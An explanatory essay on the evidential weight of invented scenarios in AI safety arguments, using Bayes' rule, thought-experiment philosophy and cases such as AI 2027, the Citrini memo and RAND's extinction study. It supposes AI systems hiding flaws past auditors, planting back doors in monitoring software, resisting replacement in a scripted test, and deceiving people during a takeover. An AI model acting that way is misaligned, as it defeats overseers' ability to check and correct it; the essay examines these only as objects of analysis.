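# How much evidence illustrative scenarios provide in AI safety arguments

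## What illustrative scenarios are and how safety arguments use them

An illustrative scenario is an invented, concrete sequence of events used to explain or support a claim about the risks or safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It may take up a few lines of a technical paper or run to the length of a novella, with named characters and dates. Writers on AI safety use such scenarios in place of accident records because many of the harms that worry them have never happened, and some involve systems that nobody has built yet. It is hard to say how much evidence, if any, these scenarios provide.

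The use of illustrative scenarios predates the current debate about AI. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) traces it to Cold War wargames at RAND, an American defence research organisation, and to the "day after" exercises RAND developed in the 1990s. One of these, published in 1996, depicted Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. By October 2026, AI companies were running their own "day after" exercises about the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Lawson accepts that planning ahead is worthwhile, but he regards many of these exercises as sophisticated marketing, aimed in this case at members of Congress.

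### Four uses

A *narrative forecast* tells readers what its authors expect to happen, and when. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through the few years after its publication as the company builds AI that surpasses human abilities. The details are specific. For example, training OpenBrain's model Agent-1 takes 200 times as much computation as training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The authors presented the scenario as their best guess and sensibly justified the detail by saying that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right.

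A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. Engineers often write one as a table or a diagram, but it can also be a story. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains a good example. In one branch, a fictional company called OmniAI lets anyone download a capable model, with guardrails meant to stop people from retraining it for malicious purposes. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the guardrails without making the model any worse. Uncensored copies spread, and hackers use them to swamp retailers and municipal governments with ransomware. These are the actors and the steps, and the condition is that nobody can recall a model once it is on the internet. A threat model is a weaker claim than a forecast, since its author needs to believe only that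 the events could happen.

In a *scripted test*, researchers write a fictional situation and place a real AI model in it. They might tell the model that it handles email for an invented company, plant a message implying that the company will replace it at five o'clock, and record what it does next. The researchers choose everything the model responds to, but they do not write its response.

The fourth use is the *hazard story* in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A hazard story describes one way the system could cause harm, so that the author can address it. Suppose a developer wants to let a model write code on the company's own servers. The developer might describe how the model could insert a back door into the monitoring software, then present test results meant to show that reviewers would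 catch it. Here the author wants the harmful plan to fail. The safety case does not address hazards the developer never thought of or preferred not to write down.

### Who decides how the story ends

A small example is useful for keeping track of what a scenario's author does. It takes three sentences:

> A model that has learned to pass audits writes software for a regional power grid. It hides a flaw in the code for disconnecting overloaded lines. A team of auditors examines the software before it goes into service.

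In one ending, the auditors run their usual checks, find nothing wrong and approve the software. On the first very hot day of July, overloaded lines stay connected, equipment burns out and the region loses power. In the other ending, an auditor runs the software on records from an old storm and sees a line stay connected when it should have disconnected, and the grid operator withdraws the software.

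Only the author's choice separates these endings, since the facts about models, auditors and power grids are the same in both. The author also chose the phrase "has learned to pass audits", which seems to favour the blackout, and left open which audits the model had learned to pass. Someone who thinks auditing is too weak could publish the blackout, a company that sells audits could publish the rescue, and both stories would be coherent.

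*Author control* is the power to choose a scenario's assumptions, events and ending. Published scenarios show many signs of it. In "Plateau", another part of the CFG study, progress in AI has stalled by early 2027, and a leading company bets on one last training run with five times more computation than any public model has used. CFG wrote two continuations. In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 AI has become a cheap and useful tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, and the consequences include the uncensored copies of OmniAI's model and the ransomware. The two futures differ because CFG chose a different result for the training run in each. The second continuation is also hard to reconcile with the study's starting assumption for "Plateau", that AI capabilities hit a hard ceiling.

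Scenario writers choose their assumptions as well as their endings, but the choice of assumptions is harder to see. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay in the form of a financial memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), spend the savings on more AI, and so lay off more workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, falls by 38%. The essay describes this spiral as having no natural brake. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) identified two assumptions that let the spiral continue unchecked: that companies can cut staff so quickly, and that Washington would not respond aggressively to rising unemployment.

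Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported a longer reply by Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight argued that the spiral works only if income from labour collapses completely while the owners of capital spend nothing. He also proposed a limit that the essay omits. Replacing office workers on that scale would take far more computing power, which would drive up its price until a person was cheaper for some tasks. He cited data too, including an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over a year. The essay could still be defended, since profits have at times grown for decades while wages stagnated. But by this stage the two sides were arguing about wages, prices and job postings, which can be measured, and they were using the story to choose which data to check.

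Some critics distrust the whole genre because the author controls what happens. Pearl (2026), who has himself published a book of hypothetical scenarios, argues in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* that a speculative writer starts from an apocalyptic ending and works backwards, including only the steps that lead there. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote *AI 2027* forwards, one period at a time, without aiming at any particular ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and added the second, more hopeful ending afterwards. If that account is right, Pearl's description does not fit them. Writing forwards removes the pull of a fixed ending, but the writers still choose each step, and a long scenario has many steps.

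### Existence proofs and likelihood ratios

An *existence proof* is a single case showing that something can happen, but not how often. If investigators found one real model that had hidden a real flaw in grid software, that would disprove the claim that models never do this, though the frequency could still be one in three or one in a billion. A scripted test can provide an existence proof about a model's behaviour because someone observed the behaviour, but the power-grid story can't because nobody observed the events it describes.

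To say how strongly an observation supports a claim, statisticians use the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when beliefs are stated as odds:

**odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

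In symbols, for a claim H and an observation E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not H))

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides flaws in its code, which is odds of 1 to 9. She has a test that raises an alarm for 60% of models that hide flaws and for 15% of models that do not. The alarm sounds. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability rises to 4/13, about 31%. If the alarm had not sounded, the ratio would have been 40/85, about 0.47, and the probability would have dropped to about 5%. A ratio of 1 would have left the probability at 10%.

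The same calculation applies when the observation is a story. Suppose the claim is that auditors usually miss hidden flaws, and the observation is that someone has published the blackout version of the power-grid scenario. The author could have written that version just as easily whether auditors usually miss such flaws or usually catch them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 unless something besides the author's preference shaped the ending.

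### How far recent scenarios have travelled

Stories can be quite influential even when their likelihood ratio is doubtful. Lawson complains that news media treat the scenarios in catastrophe exercises as evidence of the threat, and treat serious people's worry as a further reason to worry. Three AI scenarios published in 2025 and 2026 reached policymakers or investors.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. US vice president JD Vance says he read it, according to Pearl. Axios' *First look* (2026) also named Vance as a reader in July 2026, when the group behind the scenario published a follow-up essay that calls for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. This shows only modest influence, since neither report ties the scenario to a decision he made. Still, people in government evidently cared about its dates. When one of its creators temporarily pushed them back,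 White House adviser Sriram Krishnan felt misled, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus, a persistent critic, had objected from the start that people were taking a work of fiction too seriously.

The Citrini essay, about 7,000 words long, spread faster. It appeared on Sunday, 22 February 2026, and the social media post that launched it drew 19 million views in a day. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

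The word "partly" matters because the fall had other reported causes. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press report of that day's trading, attributed the fall to new tariffs and a general fear of AI competition, and did not mention Citrini. Some of the largest losses had other apparent causes. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, lost 9.8% as a new security tool from the AI developer Anthropic pushed down share prices across the industry, and DIGIT also attributed a 13% drop in IBM's shares to Anthropic.

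The better evidence that the essay had an effect comes from the companies it singled out. It described AI agents finding ways around the fees that card networks charge, and the card companies' shares then fell. They dropped by as much as 5% in a single session, according to Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026), while DIGIT reported falls of 7% for American Express and 6% for Mastercard. Tariffs do not obviously explain why card networks would fall more than the market as a whole. The essay therefore probably moved a few share prices, but these figures do not show how much it added to the fall in the index. The selling faded within two weeks, while the idea about card fees lasted longer and came up in companies' earnings calls.

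In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio production of *The War of the Worlds*, which alarmed thousands of Americans even though it included reminders that it was a drama. Citrini's preface also seems to have done little to prevent alarm.

"Europe 2031" followed on 11 June 2026. Its eight authors, who describe themselves as AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, tell an 18,000-word story about a fictional European Commission official who cannot persuade her superiors to take AI seriously. By the end, the United States is rationing Europe's access to advanced AI and the European Union is breaking up. Daan Juijn, one of the authors, said that they wanted to reach people emotionally and to "wake up the European continent", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences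 of European inaction*. The scenario seems to have reached some of its intended readers. Pearl, citing *The Guardian*, writes that members of the European Parliament have read it and that it has informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. This evidence is second-hand and weaker than Vance's own statement about *AI 2027*.

Author control matters more in *Europe 2031* than in the other two cases, because the scenario comes with five policy recommendations. These include investment in computing on a scale that Europe has never attempted in peacetime and a coalition of middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan. *Europe 2031* acknowledges that AI also brings risks from bioweapons and from loss of control over AI systems, but leaves them aside to concentrate on European sovereignty. The five-year story follows only a Europe that fails to act, so an official who reads it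 learns what the authors expect from inaction but has to take their word that the five measures would have turned out better.

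## What a coherent scenario can and cannot prove

Writers use scenarios to support claims that an outcome is possible, that it is probable, or that a safeguard works. Readers of *Europe 2031* could come away believing that AI could break up the European Union, that it probably will if officials carry on as they are, and that the five recommended measures would prevent it. A reader can easily accept that the breakup is possible and still doubt the other two claims.

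Some authors claim only that their scenarios are possible. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), for example, describes events in which AI kills all or almost all humans and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Even this modest claim needs more than a coherent story. A story can be coherent, meaning that its events do not contradict one another, and still include something physically impossible, such as travel faster than light. To show that a scenario could happen in the real world, an author needs reasons from outside the story to think that each step can happen and that the steps can happen together.

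### Why one failure proves more than one success

Suppose a company sells software for power grids and claims that no hidden flaw could cause a blackout, because auditors examine the software first. A critic needs only one counterexample. She describes a flaw that would cause a blackout, but only when lines carry more than 95% of their rated load. Programmers know how to write such a flaw, and according to the company's test plan, the auditors never examine how the software behaves above 80%. Those two facts make her invented scenario enough to refute the company's claim, even if no blackout has happened.

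The company might reply with the rescue version, in which an auditor catches the flaw in time. This story could be just as realistic, but it covers one flaw and one alert auditor. Let p stand for any path that events could take, and let F(p) mean that path p ends in a blackout:

- **The company's claim:** for every p, not F(p)
- **The critic's story:** for some p, F(p)
- **The company's story:** for some p, not F(p)

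The critic's story contradicts the company's claim. The company's story is consistent with the claim, but it is also consistent with the critic's story, since auditors can catch one flaw and miss another. The critic has not shown that a blackout is likely, because the flaw she describes might turn up only once in a thousand years.

The critic used what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a "necessity refuter". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), this is a thought experiment that refutes a statement by showing that something the statement rules out is possible. The outcome it describes can be good or bad. If someone claims that advanced AI will inevitably kill everyone, one sound story of survival refutes the claim. Failure stories have the advantage in safety arguments only because the people who defend a system tend to be the ones making sweeping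 claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rival thought experiment to a defence lawyer's alternative account of a crime, which needs just enough plausibility to raise a reasonable doubt. That standard suits a counterexample to the claim that failure is impossible, but it works much less well against the claim that failure is rare, because that claim already allows for some failures.

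### Where an imagined case gets its force

Philosophers of science have long debated how people can learn about the world by imagining it. Most of their examples come from physics, but the main positions also apply quite well to stories about AI.

Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. It draws a conclusion from what people already know or assume, so it can be no better than its premises and its reasoning. Norton tests this view on pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. One pair concerns a helicopter rotor that pushes a mass m of air downwards each second at speed v, which produces a lift of mv. If an engineer doubles the rotor's radius, it sweeps four times the area. If she also halves its speed of rotation, the rotor pushes 2m of air each second at speed v/2, so the lift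 is still mv. Repeating this forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that does not turn and still produces lift. But a motionless rotor of ordinary size produces no lift, however many times its size is doubled, which leads to an infinitely large motionless rotor without lift. Both arguments look fine at first. At least one of them must contain a false premise or a bad inference, and on Norton's view the only way to choose between them is to find that error.

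The blackout and the rescue are a similar pair. Written out as an argument, the blackout story looks like this:

1. A model that has learned to pass audits can hide a flaw in grid software.
2. The auditors' checks do not find the flaw.
3. The grid operator puts software into service if it passes the audit.
4. On a very hot day, the flaw keeps overloaded lines connected and equipment burns out.
5. Therefore the region loses power.

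The rescue story changes only the premise about the auditors' checks. One way to decide which story to believe is to plant flaws in grid software and count how many the auditors find. If they find 95 out of 100, the rescue story is better supported, at least for flaws like the planted ones. The month and the region make the blackout easier to picture but add nothing to the argument.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about AI stories. It argues that a narrative is not evidence in itself, because someone can always find another with a different ending. One of its examples is a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Alchemists in the parable keep trying to turn lead into gold, although the king will execute anyone who fails, along with their whole village.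 The post's author took the gold to stand for a godlike AI that nobody can make, and the king's threat for the bankruptcy awaiting AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for making AI share human aims, and the king for an AI that kills everyone. The complaint is fair when a story stands alone. But if a story's premises are well supported, a critic who writes another with a happier ending also has to say which premise is false.

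Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that a few thought experiments do more than rearrange what people already know. His favourite is Galileo's argument against Aristotle's view that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If a heavy cannonball (H) is tied to a light musket ball (L), the pair is heavier than the cannonball alone, so it should fall faster (H + L > H). But the musket ball should also slow the cannonball down, so the pair should fall more slowly (H + L < H). The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed (H = L = H + L). Brown points out that Galileo used no new data. He also argues that the result is not a truth of logic, because bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. That would produce no similar contradiction, since tying two red things together does not make anything redder. He concludes that people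 can sometimes grasp a law of nature directly, by a kind of intellectual perception.

Norton replies that nobody could tell when this perception of laws had gone wrong. People know that eyesight fails in the dark, but they know of no similar conditions under which the perception of laws fails. The dispute makes little difference to the power-grid story, because Brown himself says that only a small number of thought experiments work as Galileo's does, and Galileo's relied on a contradiction. Auditors could miss a flaw or find it without any contradiction, and how often they do each depends on the auditors.

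Tamar Gendler takes a position between the two. In *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), she argues that picturing a scene can produce a new belief much as seeing it would, and that the mental image may be essential. The process is fallible, but she thinks it can be reliable enough in certain contexts to justify the resulting beliefs. For example, people who picture a sofa in a narrow hallway are often right about whether it will fit, because they have moved furniture before. A grid engineer who has worked through several heatwaves might likewise picture the hot afternoon in the blackout story and realise that a second line would fail next, drawing on experience she may never have put into words. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI far more capable than people, so vivid images of one deserve much less trust.

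The economist Robert Sugden's idea of a "credible world" helps in judging stories that are too loose to write out as a proof. In 2000 he asked how economists can learn from models that are obviously unrealistic. He answered that a good model describes an invented world that could be real given what people know about how things work, rather like the world of a realistic novel. One of his examples was Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin are placed on a board and a player moves any coin that has too few neighbours of its own kind. The board ends up sharply divided even if the rule requires only a modest share of similar neighbours. Real people may have a mild preference for neighbours like themselves, so it is reasonable to suspect that the same cause is at work in real cities. The Citrini memo about mass lay-offs can be judged in the same way. Its spiral is credible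 if its companies behave like real ones. Frank Flight in effect objected that they do not, because they keep replacing workers with AI however expensive computing power becomes.

The philosopher of history William Dray introduced the other idea, the *how-possibly explanation*, in 1957. Suppose a radio listener hears that a baseball player has caught a ball near the top of a twenty-foot fence. The listener thinks this is impossible until someone mentions that there was a ladder. The ladder removes the obstacle that made the catch seem impossible, but it does not show that the catch was likely. A failure scenario can do the same if its author knows what the obstacle is. In the power-grid case, the obstacle was the audit, and the flaw could get past it by taking effect only at loads outside the test plan.

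### RAND's search for a path to extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which used scenarios to test a hypothesis. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One good scenario would have refuted it. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

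They examined three threats.

Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

An engineered pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of about 8 billion, it would have to kill roughly 99.99994%. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes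 the report as concluding that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

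The gas scenario is a good example of a how-possibly explanation. Extinction is hard to cause because people live everywhere, but a hotter atmosphere would reach them all. According to The Sociable, the report described this scenario as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It was only "potential" because the team also found it unclear what AI would contribute. They had identified a way for *someone* to cause extinction, but had not shown that an AI could organise the factories and hide them from international monitoring.

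The study also listed four things an AI would need in any of the three scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people. The last requirement rules out some otherwise coherent stories. An AI that spreads a plague by drone would also kill the people who run its power stations, and the team expected the infrastructure that AI currently depends on to shut down before the AI could hunt for survivors. Sorensen calls a thought experiment that shows two things cannot both hold a "possibility refuter", though this one works only as long as machines need human maintainers.

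The team was sceptical that a route to extinction existed, so its finding that greenhouse gases could provide one is fairly good evidence that the route is physically possible. Its failure to find a nuclear route is weaker evidence that none exists, because three people may have missed something. The team also assessed each threat mainly by itself, although it acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them, for instance by firing nuclear weapons at places that a plague had spared. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can always ask for one more detail.

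The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, criticised the study's framing in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It asked why a future AI should limit itself to three methods. It also argued that RAND had the order of events wrong, because conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

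This is a serious objection, and it stands despite RAND's figures. Survivors in remote places matter less if the AI has centuries to find them, and an AI in control could keep its human maintainers alive until it had built machines to replace them. But the Rotterdam comparison leaves out that the bombing came on the fifth day of a ground invasion, and that the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy the country. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate the media, steal money and hire people, but does not explain how that would give it the power to enforce a surrender. Some commenters on the post found this unsatisfying and asked for a concrete example.

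The Observatory conceded that its own account was speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are far more sceptical of such risks, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and similarly concluded that people cannot prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That may be true of a whole scenario, but people can check parts of it, such as the number of warheads, the tonnage of gas and the dependence of data centres on human labour. These details changed what the RAND team was willing to conclude.

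### Does a risk argument need a path?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the demand for a specific path is a mistake. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a chess game against former world champion Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player can be confident of losing without knowing which moves Carlsen will make, and will probably lose even if Carlsen starts without a rook. Yudkowsky made the same point about Garry Kasparov, another former champion, in an older essay collected on Read the Sequences. He could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov was trying to win and believed him strong enough to do it. He also wrote that a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can predict where the car will end up, but not the turns it will take.

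The point about prediction is correct, and it reveals a weakness in rebutting scenarios one at a time. Someone who shows that an AI could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons has ruled out only one path, just as a chess player who blocks one attack can still lose to another. But Norton's method also applies to the chess example, which has at least three premises: the opponent wants to win, the opponent is much more skilled, and the starting position gives that skill enough to work with. In chess, the rules specify the aim and the pieces, and thousands of recorded games establish the skill. The airport example also relies on a premise like the third, since the friend's passenger assumes that a road to the airport exists. For a future AI, each premise needs its own support.

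Critics concentrate on the starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests the analogy with AlphaZero, a chess program made by Google DeepMind. The post puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and a grandmaster at about 2,500. It takes a pawn to be worth around 200 points, an estimate by Larry Kaufman. Without its queen, AlphaZero would drop to about 1,500. The Elo formula gives the share of points that player A should expect against player B:

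**expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))**

With the grandmaster 1,000 Elo points ahead, AlphaZero's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^2.5), or about 0.3%. By this calculation, a program that no human can beat in a fair game would lose almost every game it started without a queen.

The same arithmetic also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about the rook. Players usually count a rook as five pawns, or 1,000 rating points here. Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, so without a rook he would play at about 1,880, which is still better than nearly all chess players but well below master level. The two sides therefore agree that skill can make up for only a limited lack of resources, but they disagree about how large the AI's handicap would be.

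Chess can't settle that, partly because the conversion from pawns to points is rough and probably fails for handicaps as large as a queen. AlphaZero had also trained on games with equal sides. Programmers have since trained a version of another engine, Leela, to play without a knight, and grandmasters get balanced games against it. More importantly, a chess player can't hire extra pieces, while an AI with money could reduce its handicap as it went along by paying people to do things for it. But the real world also imposes delays that chess does not. Factories take time to build, and an AI may have to wait for the results of experiments.

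It is therefore reasonable to ask how an AI would overcome the obstacles present in every scenario, but not to demand the exact sequence of events. RAND's four requirements are a good starting point. Someone who expects an AI to win need not say which weapon it would use, but should have some explanation of how it would keep the electricity on after its human maintainers were dead. A sceptic who relies on that obstacle should say what would happen once robots could do the maintenance.

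The choice of argument also affects what people can do about the risk. If its premises hold, the chess analogy gives a reason not to build the opponent, but it doesn't help people choose between defences because it does not identify the attack. Vermeer rejects a shutdown of AI development because people care a great deal about AI's benefits, a value judgement that no extinction scenario could establish. He proposes reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Each proposal follows from a path that his team examined, and they would offer little protection against an AI that found a different one.

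## How to calculate the weight of a story its author chose

One hidden flaw is enough to refute a claim of perfect auditing, however many ideas the critic discarded before finding it. But most people who read a blackout story want to know how likely a blackout is. How much the story should change their estimate depends heavily on the ideas its author discarded and the author's reasons for writing it. Bayes' rule can account for both. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often scenario writers succeed or how many drafts they discard.

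### What the reader observes

A reader of the power-grid story has observed only that a particular author, who wanted to write a coherent story about a blackout, managed to do so. Let H again be the claim that auditors usually miss hidden flaws, and let E be the observation that this author produced the story. Suppose a capable writer succeeds with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.90 if H is false:

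**likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06**

For a reader who starts at a probability of 10%, this raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.117, so the story should raise her probability by half a percentage point, to about 10.5%.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* gives a reason to lower the weight further. It describes two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and a clever arguer who works for whichever owner bids more. The arguer writes the conclusion first and then looks for signs that support it, so the conclusion is evidence only of who bid more. A curious inquirer studies the boxes before writing down "85%", and that number is evidence of where the diamond is because other signs would have led to another number.

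The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, correctly replies that convincing arguments take work, and that a clever arguer can't produce one for many false claims. The arguer's conclusion shows nothing about the diamond, but the quality of the case for it might. The gap between 0.95 and 0.90 represents the extra difficulty of making a convincing case for a false claim. It is small because an author can easily make a story support one.

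A harder task would widen the gap. Suppose the author must supply working grid software with a hidden flaw that passes the auditors' actual tests. She might manage this with probability 0.60 if auditors usually miss such flaws and 0.10 if they usually catch them. The ratio is then 6, which raises the reader's probability that auditors usually miss such flaws from 10% to 40%. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the code, so the author could leave out story details such as the hot day in July.

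### How discarded drafts weaken a story

LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the standard example. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them.

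If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, that the coin favours heads. If he reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 2³ × (1/2)⁷, or 1 to 16. If he speaks only when all ten flips together make a bias towards heads more than 98% likely, at least eight flips were heads, and the odds are at least 64 to 1. The listener can't interpret his report until she knows, or guesses, his rule for choosing what to report.

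An author with a drawer full of drafts is in the speaker's position. Suppose that a path drawn at random from the ways events could go ends in failure with probability p. It ends well with probability 1 − p, and n independent paths all end well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

**P(at least one of n drafts fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Now compare a world in which 10% of paths fail with one in which 5% do.

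| Drafts written | Chance of at least one failure if p = 0.10 | Chance if p = 0.05 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 22.6% | 1.81 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 40.1% | 1.62 |
| 20 | 87.8% | 64.2% | 1.37 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 1.08 |

A single randomly chosen draft that fails doubles the odds in favour of the more dangerous world. Learning that an author found a failure among 50 drafts hardly changes those odds, because she would probably have found one in either world.

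The drafts she left unpublished may even be evidence against her. If exactly one of the 50 drafts failed, the ratio for the full set is 2 × (0.90/0.95)⁴⁹, or about 0.14, which favours the safer world by seven to one. It would take at least four failures in 50 to favour the more dangerous world. A company looking for a reassuring story would find one more easily, since its first random draft would end well 90% of the time in the more dangerous world and 95% of the time in the safer one.

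The formula can overstate a story's weight because it assumes that failure occurs in drafts about as often as it would in real events. In practice, the failure rate in drafts may depend mostly on the author's imagination. If it depends on nothing else, even a single draft chosen at random has a ratio of 1.

Discarding drafts also doesn't weaken a scenario as evidence unless the endings influenced which draft was kept. Kokotajlo and colleagues scrapped a complete draft of *AI 2027* and explored many other branches, but they say they were choosing what seemed most plausible. If they were, the ending is what well-informed people expected, and it deserves as much weight as their judgement, however many branches they discarded.

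### When nobody knows how many drafts there were

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, usually with a seller in place of the author. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but cannot lie. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

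If several auditing firms could each prove what share of planted flaws they catch, the best firm would publish its score. Customers would then expect less of the firms that stayed silent, which would give the second-best firm a reason to publish too. The same reasoning applies to each next-best firm, until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing.

Scenario authors face little of this pressure because readers can't see that anything is missing. Their situation is closer to Milgrom's second case, in which the buyer can take in only k of the N observations. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he showed her. Similarly, few officials have time for more than one or two 18,000-word stories. An official who reads the most alarming of 50 drafts can discount it correctly, provided she knows both how it was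 chosen and how many drafts there were.

Milgrom mentioned the case in which the buyer cannot verify N, but did not explore it. Gao (2022) explores it in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*. In her model, a sender with a lot of data and bad news drops observations until the rest looks like the complete data of a sender with less data and better news. The receiver can't tell the two apart, so she is somewhat sceptical of both. Senders with large datasets gain from this, while honest senders with good news but little data lose, because they disclose everything and the receiver still doubts them.

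The same thing happens with drafts. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an author wrote one draft or 50, and that the author publishes a failure whenever she has one:

- **If 10% of paths fail:** ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.995 ≈ 0.547
- **If 5% of paths fail:** ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.923 ≈ 0.487

The ratio is about 1.1. For an author who wrote only one draft it is 2, but she can't claim that figure unless she can prove there were no other drafts. Readers are right to be suspicious, because more than nine in ten of the failure stories they see would come from authors who wrote 50 drafts.

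Gao's model also gives reason for caution about publications that look balanced, because a sender may keep some unfavourable observations when a dataset without any would look suspicious. A think tank that publishes four hopeful scenarios and one grim one might have sampled them fairly, or it might have chosen the mix that readers would find most believable.

Real readers may not discount a chosen story as they should. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which one player, the researcher, could manipulate the choice of a sample to win approval from another, the evaluator. The researchers behaved as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

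### Persuasion without hiding anything

An author can gain an advantage even if she reports every result, because she decides what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation and must by law report what it finds. The judge knows the design.

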